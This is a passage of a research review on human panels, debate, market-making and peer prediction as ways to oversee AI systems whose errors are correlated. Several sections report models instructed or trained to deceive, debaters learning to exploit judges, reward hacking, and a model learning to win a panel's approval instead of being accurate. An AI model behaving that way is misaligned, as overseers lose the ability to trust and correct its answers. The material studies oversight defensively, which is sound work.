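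Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading each model's judgment from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the models, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

### Weak areas that researchers have measured

**Conditional questions.** According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems didn't seem to fully understand what conditional questions mean. Suppose the foundry has a 20% chance of losing its largest customer, and would then have a 50% chance of closing. A system that answers 10% when asked how likely the foundry is to close if it loses that customer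 has given the chance of both events happening. If every system did this, all their forecasts would be too low. But systems can all do badly on these questions without making the same mistake, and Alexander doesn't report whether their errors went in the same direction.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that language models' forecasting ability varied greatly with the subject and framing of the questions. An organiser therefore can't assume that a model's record on elections carries over to questions about suppliers.

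**Local knowledge.** The best measured example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, concerns written rules. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote failed even though a model in the group had the right answer.

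**The speed of AI progress.** Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI advances every year. Alexander cites one example from summer 2026, when both groups gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One forecast proves little, but there is other evidence of underestimation. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

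Even specialists who adjusted for recent acceleration could underestimate AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews a mid-January forecast of the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, though the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

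Some forecasters instead overestimated progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The direction of the error also depends on what people measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those reported by OpenAI and 41 times those reported by Google.

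On the mathematics question, an organiser who asked superforecasters to check the AI systems would have received the same low forecast from both, and the agreement would have looked like independent confirmation. Human forecasts can reveal an AI system's mistake only if the people don't make the same one, and even great skill at general forecasting doesn't guarantee that. AI specialists would have been a better choice for this subject, although those who work for AI companies have a commercial reason to predict fast progress.

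### Weak areas that are still conjecture

Nobody seems to have measured how much accuracy AI forecasters lose by missing unwritten facts such as the driver's request for cash. Every system that relies on the delivery records should be too low on the foundry's next shipment. If another supplier has just won a large order that it hasn't announced, every system would be too high on that supplier. Across many suppliers, these errors could cancel out and leave no average bias, even though the systems all err in the same direction on each one.

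AI systems plausibly also struggle with changes that break with past data. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information? (2025)* tested small language models on whether a news story should raise a forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters strongly favoured leaving it unchanged. A system with that habit would be slow to react when the foundry's owner stopped answering the phone. However, these models are far smaller than the leading ones. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, list producing reliable probabilities under changed conditions among the field's unsolved problems.

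### How to look for a blind spot

An organiser doesn't know the answers to the current questions, but can look for patterns in the models' errors on questions that have already resolved. The organiser divides these questions into slices by subject, wording or time horizon, then calculates each model's average error in each slice, keeping the plus or minus sign. If several models err in the same direction, the slice may be a blind spot.

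Each slice needs a fairly large number of questions. For models with a Brier score of about 0.16, the margin of error on the average lean (one standard error) is roughly 40 points divided by the square root of the number of questions. That is 8 points for Spiro's 24 technology questions, so the models' lean of 24.9 points stands out. For the 31 economics questions it is 7 points, so a lean of 7.9 could be luck. To narrow these margins, the organiser needs more questions. Testing more models on the same questions barely helps, because the outcomes are the same.

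*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation (2026)* describes an AI system that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. About 3.9% of its questions were unusable, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The system doesn't yet handle conditional questions.

Some forecasting errors can be detected before the outcome is known. If a model gives a 60% chance that a shipment will be missed and a 60% chance that it will arrive on time, at least one number is wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to set a lower limit on the errors two models share. They give both models pairs of opposite claims, of which exactly one is true, and count how often both models accept both claims. If that happens on 6 pairs out of 100, the models share at least 6 errors, whichever claims are true.

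The limit can be far too low. If two models both give a 5% chance of a missed shipment and a 95% chance of an on-time one, their answers are consistent, even if the foundry is about to close and both forecasts are badly wrong. In the tests, after a correction for the models' tendency to say "yes", contradictions in their answers revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset.

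The organiser can sort unresolved questions by the gap between the human and machine forecasts, then look for groups of questions where people's forecasts are consistently higher or consistently lower than the machines'. If buyers keep giving higher risks than every model for small, family-owned suppliers, that group is worth examining. The gap doesn't show who is right, and there may be no gap where people make the same error as the machines. Comparing machines only with one another misses even more errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, a second model's answers differed from the more accurate model's on only about 40% of the questions the more accurate model got wrong.

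The organiser can test AI systems on questions whose answers it holds back. The factory, for example, has a log of last year's deliveries that no AI company has trained on. It can give several systems the records up to a certain date, ask about the shipments that followed, and compare their forecasts with the log. Xu and colleagues describe two ways such a test can go wrong. The material given to the model may contain information from after the forecast date, such as a supplier rating updated later. The outcome may also have been in the model's training data, which is a serious risk with public events.

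The Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game, for conditional questions. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe an outcome that real life would never reveal. The factory can't replay its suppliers' decisions, and its log contains no answers about castings that should last sixty years.

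## Using human reports to oversee AI systems

The factory can ask its inspectors now whether an AI system's answer about its castings looks right, since it can't wait sixty years to learn whether the answer was right. The inspectors' reports then become an oversight signal, meaning information used to score, train or check an AI system's answers.

Much of the design of forecasting contests also applies to overseeing AI systems. People should still be paid mainly for what the machines lack, and they should still answer before they see the machine's answer. Judging an AI system's claims can be easier than forecasting because an expert can often settle a claim about the present, for example by cutting open a casting. But it can also be harder, because a mistaken answer may come with a persuasive explanation, and training can make these explanations more persuasive.

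The right design depends on what the factory does with the reports. If it uses them to flag answers for an expert to review, a false alarm wastes only one review. If it uses them to compare two AI systems, the panel can make many mistakes as long as it judges both equally harshly. If it uses them as a reward in training, even a rare mistake by the panel can do damage, because training favours whatever earns the reward.

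### Flagging mistakes that all the models share

Suppose several AI systems read the factory's supplier documents and agree that 100 claims are true, such as that a certain batch meets the standard for bridges. Ten of the claims are false. Five people judge each claim independently, and each person is right 70% of the time on the false claims and 80% of the time on the 90 true ones. An expert reviews every claim that at least three of the five people reject.

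If each person is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵,

which is 83.7% on the false claims and 94.2% on the sound ones. The panel therefore flags about 8 of the 10 errors and 5 of the 90 sound claims. The expert finds most of the errors in 14 reviews, whereas 14 claims picked at random would contain one or two. Yet each person is right on only 79% of the claims, compared with 90% for the models.

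The result depends heavily on how people reach their answers:

| How the five people judge | Errors flagged (of 10) | Sound claims flagged (of 90) | Reviews needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 8.4 | 5.2 | 13.6 |
| All copy one colleague | 7.0 | 18.0 | 25.0 |
| Each adopts the models' answer half the time | 2.4 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| Independently, but they accept false claims as often as sound ones | 0.6 | 5.2 | 5.8 |

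If people consult the models first and adopt their answer half the time, the panel misses more than three-quarters of the errors. A manager who didn't know this would see the short list of flagged claims as good news. In the last row, people share the models' mistake, so their flags are no better than a random selection, and adding more people doesn't help.

The factory can also change the threshold. Reviewing every claim that at least two people reject would catch 9.7 of the 10 errors but take 33 reviews. As models improve, a smaller share of the flagged claims will be errors. If the models were wrong on 1 claim in 1,000, the same five people would flag about 58 sound claims for every error the models made.

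### Scoring and training models

To estimate how often a model is wrong, the factory doesn't need to know which claims are false. It can correct for the panel's known mistakes:

error rate = (share of claims rejected − 0.058) / (0.837 − 0.058).

In the example, the panel rejects 13.6% of the first model's claims, and the formula correctly estimates an error rate of 10%. But suppose a second model is also wrong 10% of the time, and its explanations are so convincing that the panel catches only half of its errors. The panel rejects 10.2% of its claims, and the formula puts its error rate at 5.7%. The factory would wrongly conclude that the second model makes far fewer mistakes. To avoid this, the factory can rewrite both models' answers in the same plain format and estimate the panel's catch rate separately for each model on claims with known answers.

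The panel's errors matter more when its judgments are used to train a model. If the model receives a reward of 1 whenever the panel accepts its answer, a sound claim earns 0.94 on average and a false one 0.16, so training initially favours sound claims. But if the panel accepts one kind of false claim 99% of the time, that kind earns more than a sound claim, and training will make it more common.

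### People as a second opinion on facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people could improve an AI fact-checker. It used 1,918 sentences from answers that the company's Gemini models had given to users. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed. When that share was 62% or less, people decided instead.

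| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI checker | 87.7% |
| AI checker, with people deciding where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was low (71.3% against 60.5%). Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain is probably a little overstated. The last row also mixes two effects, because its raters came from a later round and some had practised in earlier ones. In a third round, practised raters working without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, and showing raters the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference.

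People's accuracy also depended on how much of the AI's work they saw. Seeing its reasoning and verdict made them more accurate on sentences it had judged correctly and less accurate on those it had got wrong. Seeing only search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly warns that a rater "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation may always defer to the machine.

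This design would miss many shared blind spots, because it consults people only when the AI is unsure. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where it was confident enough to keep its own answer. To find confident mistakes, a factory has to send people some confident answers as well, chosen at random or from subjects where people may have private information.

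### When people read the answer first

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to how most people check a chatbot. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first stated a probability, then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

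GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants answered 74% correctly without the guidance and 73% with it, so weeks of paid checking did no better than accepting every GPT-4 answer. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict it, which is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where to look. Experts judged that only 39% of the guiding questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

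Everyone in the study saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research, so the study can't show how well they would have done without that answer. A newer model that is right more often would give a non-expert even more reason to defer to it.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people talking with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This is sensible, but people can't use it to catch the model's errors on subjects they know nothing about.

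### Two models arguing in front of a judge

In a debate, two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks one. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can supervise answers they couldn't check alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can change a judge's mistaken belief.

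They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on 100 aspects of ten little-known technologies. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides for three turns. The experiment had 507 human participants across five versions, and in each version about half held a false belief about the general topic. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which could be true or false.

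| Judge | Right before | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after talking to one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, voting by confidence after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement in people's judgments is statistically significant, but their final accuracy is modest. The percentages in the first row correspond to 38 and then 53 of 92 people, and 92 coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 53 to 39 about one time in six. Voting helped more than discussion. When groups discussed the question after a debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

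The paper's title also slightly oversimplifies the results. Debate significantly helped GPT-5.2, and it helped two other models that the researchers had instructed to hold particular beliefs. Most of the leading models were far more accurate before the debates than the people were after them, probably because the models' training data contained the facts. A factory that only wanted the right answers to these questions would therefore have done better to ask a model. The study is more relevant to cases where the judge starts out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4, told to adopt a false belief about a topic, was right 13.1% of the time before the debates and 8.1% after them.

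Panels of models had the weakness expected from correlated errors. When all the judges were copies of one model, going from three to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy. In these panels, minority judges switched to the majority's answer during discussion more often when they had been right (25.8%) than when they had been wrong (17.7%). In three-judge panels of different models the pattern reversed, with minority judges switching 18.7% of the time when right and 25.8% when wrong.

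Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. The debaters had public facts to argue about. A debate between two models can't reveal the driver's request for cash if neither model has that information.

### Predicting what a person will end up believing

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed a training scheme that resembles the market scoring rule. It uses two models and a person. Suppose the question is whether a batch of castings meets the standard for bridges:

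1. The first model, the market maker, predicts how likely the inspector will think this is after hearing all the relevant arguments. It says 90%.
2. The second model, the trader, looks for whatever will move the inspector furthest from that prediction. It produces a test report on a cracked sample, and the inspector drops to 30%.
3. The market maker takes the report into account and predicts again. The trader tries something else, perhaps a label showing that the cracked sample came from another batch.
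4. They continue until the trader can't find anything that changes the prediction.

Training rewards the market maker for predicting the inspector's final opinion, and the trader for how much it changes the market maker's prediction at each step. After training, the factory keeps only the market maker. If training has worked, the market maker's first answer already accounts for anything the trader would have brought up.

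The trader must care only about its next reward. Otherwise, it could release its evidence in small pieces to collect more rewards, much as traders in a prediction market sometimes hold back what they know. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage, arguing that it should be easier to check whether a model plans more than one step ahead than how far ahead it plans.

The scheme estimates what the inspector would believe, which matches the truth only if true arguments persuade better than false ones. A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a further problem with the example of a person who can check the sum of only two numbers at a time. To confirm the sum of 1,000 numbers, that person would have to see about 1,000 small additions. A debate would need only about 10 steps, because the two sides follow only the part of the sum they disagree about. Instead of showing every addition, arguments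 could include the market maker's own answers to smaller sums, but then the person would have to trust figures that nobody has checked.

Hubinger proposed the idea without testing it in an experiment. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops a version for groups of language models and presents it as an alternative to debate. In both proposals, the market draws only on evidence the trading models already have, so the factory would still have to collect any other evidence from people.

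### Scoring models against one another

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen use peer prediction to score language models by how well their answers predict one another. A small and possibly much weaker model, the "expert", estimates the probability of model A's answer, first without model B's answer and then with it. Model B's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the second probability to the first, as in Lu and colleagues' scoring of written reviews.

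They used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, including mathematics, medicine and law, and consulted the known answers only to check the results. The scores covered the models' full written reasoning, typically 300 to 1,000 words.

In the training experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters became less accurate after training on 50,000 deceptive answers. Further training on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score, recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

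In the evaluation experiments, some models were told to answer honestly and others to deceive. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and it worked better as the size gap widened. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question itself, so it relies heavily on the answer it has read. Its prediction would then be much better after an honest answer than after a deceptive one, which would make it much worse.

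This result is encouraging for anyone who has to supervise a model more capable than they are, but the method's success varied greatly by subject. The correlation between scores and accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, near zero in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge. An expert model with 0.5 billion parameters was better at scoring individual answers than one with 7 billion, which tended to give wrong answers higher scores than correct ones. An organiser would have to choose the expert by testing several on questions with known answers.

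In theory, if all the models share the same starting beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and the one that earns them the highest reward. If their starting beliefs differ, an approximate version of this result holds for large and varied groups. Honest reporting here means that a model reports what it believes, so if all the models believe the same false thing, their honest answers will be wrong but will still predict one another well.

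Suppose three models label a batch "sound" and a fourth correctly labels it "flawed". The expert starts by giving a 50% chance that any given model will answer "sound". After reading one model's answer, the expert raises that chance for the other models to 90% if the answer was "sound", or lowers it to 20% if it was "flawed". When answers are scored against one of the mistaken models, another mistaken model scores ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 and the correct model scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92, so training on these scores would strengthen the shared mistake.

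Deception by a group can have the same effect. In one test with four models, the scores favoured the deceivers once they made up at least half the group. With a much smaller expert, the method still favoured honesty when two of the four models were deceivers and gave mixed results when three were.

These experiments didn't involve people, but people could supply the reports that the expert has to predict. If inspectors judge a random sample of batches without seeing the models' answers, a model that repeats the other models' mistake gains only if the inspectors make the same mistake.

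### Community Notes

On the social network X, people judge machine-written text on a large scale through Community Notes, a feature that adds short corrections or context to misleading posts. Volunteers write and rate the notes, and an algorithm publishes a note when people who usually disagree agree that it is helpful. In June 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* proposed letting AI systems write notes while leaving all the rating to people. X opened the system to AI writers that September.

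Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, built its largest AI writer. They report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 it proposed 41% of all notes and produced 52% of those shown publicly, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. Of the posts that received a helpful note that month, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people.

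The ratings serve all three purposes. They determine which notes the public sees. They also determine how many notes an AI writer can submit each day, based on its hit rate. This is the number of its helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by its total number of notes, excluding those that few people have rated. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. The ratings also provide training data for the company's own writing model and for the filters that discard weak drafts.

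Most of the AI writer's notes are still never shown publicly. Between 5% and 11% of the posts it wrote about ended up with one of its notes on display, depending on how the posts reached it. The writer withdraws notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This sensibly saves volunteers' time, but it could also remove a correct note before anyone with relevant knowledge has seen it.

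The evaluation measures helpfulness, speed and views, not accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study appeared before AI writers joined. Requiring agreement between people with different viewpoints should protect the system from one side's prejudices, but not from mistakes that both sides make. If a rater asks Grok, X's chatbot, about a note that Grok wrote, the rating may just feed the model's own assessment back to it.

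X has since given raters a part in the writing. In February 2026, it introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). Unlike a rating, a suggestion can contain a fact that Grok lacks.

### Arguments over paying people to check AI systems

The case for a human panel depends on people making different mistakes from the models. In Google DeepMind's data, people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences the AI found difficult. But models learned from human writing and may have picked up people's errors, as Spiro argued about forecasts. The factory can test this for its own subject by collecting false claims that every model accepts and counting how often people reject them. If people reject these claims no more often than they reject sound ones, the factory should drop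 the panel for that subject.

Contests can also pay for disagreement that proves right, because the market scoring rule pays nothing for repeating the models' answer. But someone has to check which claims are true, since few resolve on their own. In the flagging example, the factory could review the 14 flagged claims and a random tenth of the other 86, or about 23 in all. As with the earlier spot checks, payments on the randomly chosen claims would have to be ten times as large. Without the random reviews, nobody would lose money for accepting a false claim that the rest of the panel also accepted. Reviews can't settle whether a casting will last sixty years, so for that question the factory has only peer prediction or shorter-term substitutes, such as stress tests.

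A more serious objection is that people can't match the models' knowledge in many fields, and the number of such fields is growing. One answer is that people can help without being able to answer the whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama) proposes asking narrow specialists which answers are wrong. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. Similarly, the foundry's driver knows nothing about metallurgy but could refute a claim that the foundry is paying its bills on time. Jain and colleagues add that people are by definition the authority on what people want. These replies justify consulting people only on selected questions.

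Some contestants may be paid to mislead, for example by a supplier or the company whose model is being evaluated. If one of the five panel members always accepts the models' claims, the panel catches 6.5 of the 10 errors instead of 8.4. With two such members, it catches 3.4. Assigning contestants at random makes it harder for a briber to know whom to pay, and hiding which company's model wrote an answer makes it harder to favour a particular company. Mixing in claims known to be false will expose anyone who accepts everything, but not someone who lies only about one supplier.

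The last objection is that a model trained on the panel's verdicts will learn to win the panel's approval. The evidence is mixed. Carro and colleagues cite a study by Wells and co-workers in which training through debate, with a weaker model as the judge, improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite a 2026 study by Kenton and co-workers in which debate training led to less reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task properly) than a standard method did. A sensible precaution is to keep a second panel and a set of checked answers out of training. If the first panel's approval keeps rising while accuracy on the checked answers doesn't, the model is learning to persuade the panel.

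### A trial that would test the idea

None of these studies paid people for finding errors that several AI models share. An organisation with private records could run such a trial. The factory, for example, could use its laboratory tests, delivery logs and settled complaints.

The organiser would first ask several leading models about these past cases and keep the claims on which they all agree. Suppose there are 2,000 such claims, and the sealed records show that 200 are false. These 200 are better test material than errors invented by staff, which may be easier to spot. The trial can use all 200 false claims and a random 400 of the 1,800 sound ones, counting each of the 400 sound claims 4.5 times in the analysis so that they represent all 1,800. The organiser would mix the selected claims into people's ordinary checking work so that nobody knows which ones have hidden answers. This would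 also make errors less frequent, since people who meet too many may become unusually suspicious.

Each claim becomes a neutral question, such as "Did batch 114 pass the strength test?", so that people don't learn what the models said. The trial then has three arms:

- **Machine only.** More AI systems, preferably from companies whose models didn't produce the claims, estimate the chance that each one is false. The organiser spends as much on them as on each human arm.
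- **Flat pay.** Five people judge each claim for a fixed fee and list any facts behind their answer.
- **Contest.** Five other people, randomly assigned from the same pool, do the same job for the same average pay. Part of it depends on how far their probability improves on the models' saved forecast, which they don't see.

The two human arms require 6,000 judgments, or 500 hours of work at five minutes each. Participants should be people who might know something relevant, such as inspectors, drivers and accounts clerks. The organiser should ask them not to use a chatbot and should check for answers that match a chatbot's too closely.

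Each arm produces a ranking of the claims from most to least suspicious. The main measure is how many of the 200 errors appear in the top 14% of each ranking, the same share that the expert reviewed in the flagging example. The contest succeeds if it both finds more errors than flat pay and, when its reports are added to the machine-only ranking, finds more errors than that ranking alone. If only the second condition holds, the factory should collect human reports but needn't run a contest. If neither holds, it should spend the money on more AI systems or on expert reviews.

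With 200 errors, the trial would have about a 90% chance of detecting a difference between finding 84% of them and finding 70%. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take more than 900 errors. The machine-only arm may not be hard to outperform, because errors that several models share should be especially hard for another model to catch.

A good result would justify using the panel to flag answers, but not yet to train a model. To justify training, the factory would need a second stage, in which it trains a small model on the contest's verdicts and tests it on sealed cases that the panel never saw. The verdicts are fit for training only if the model's accuracy on those cases rises along with the panel's approval.
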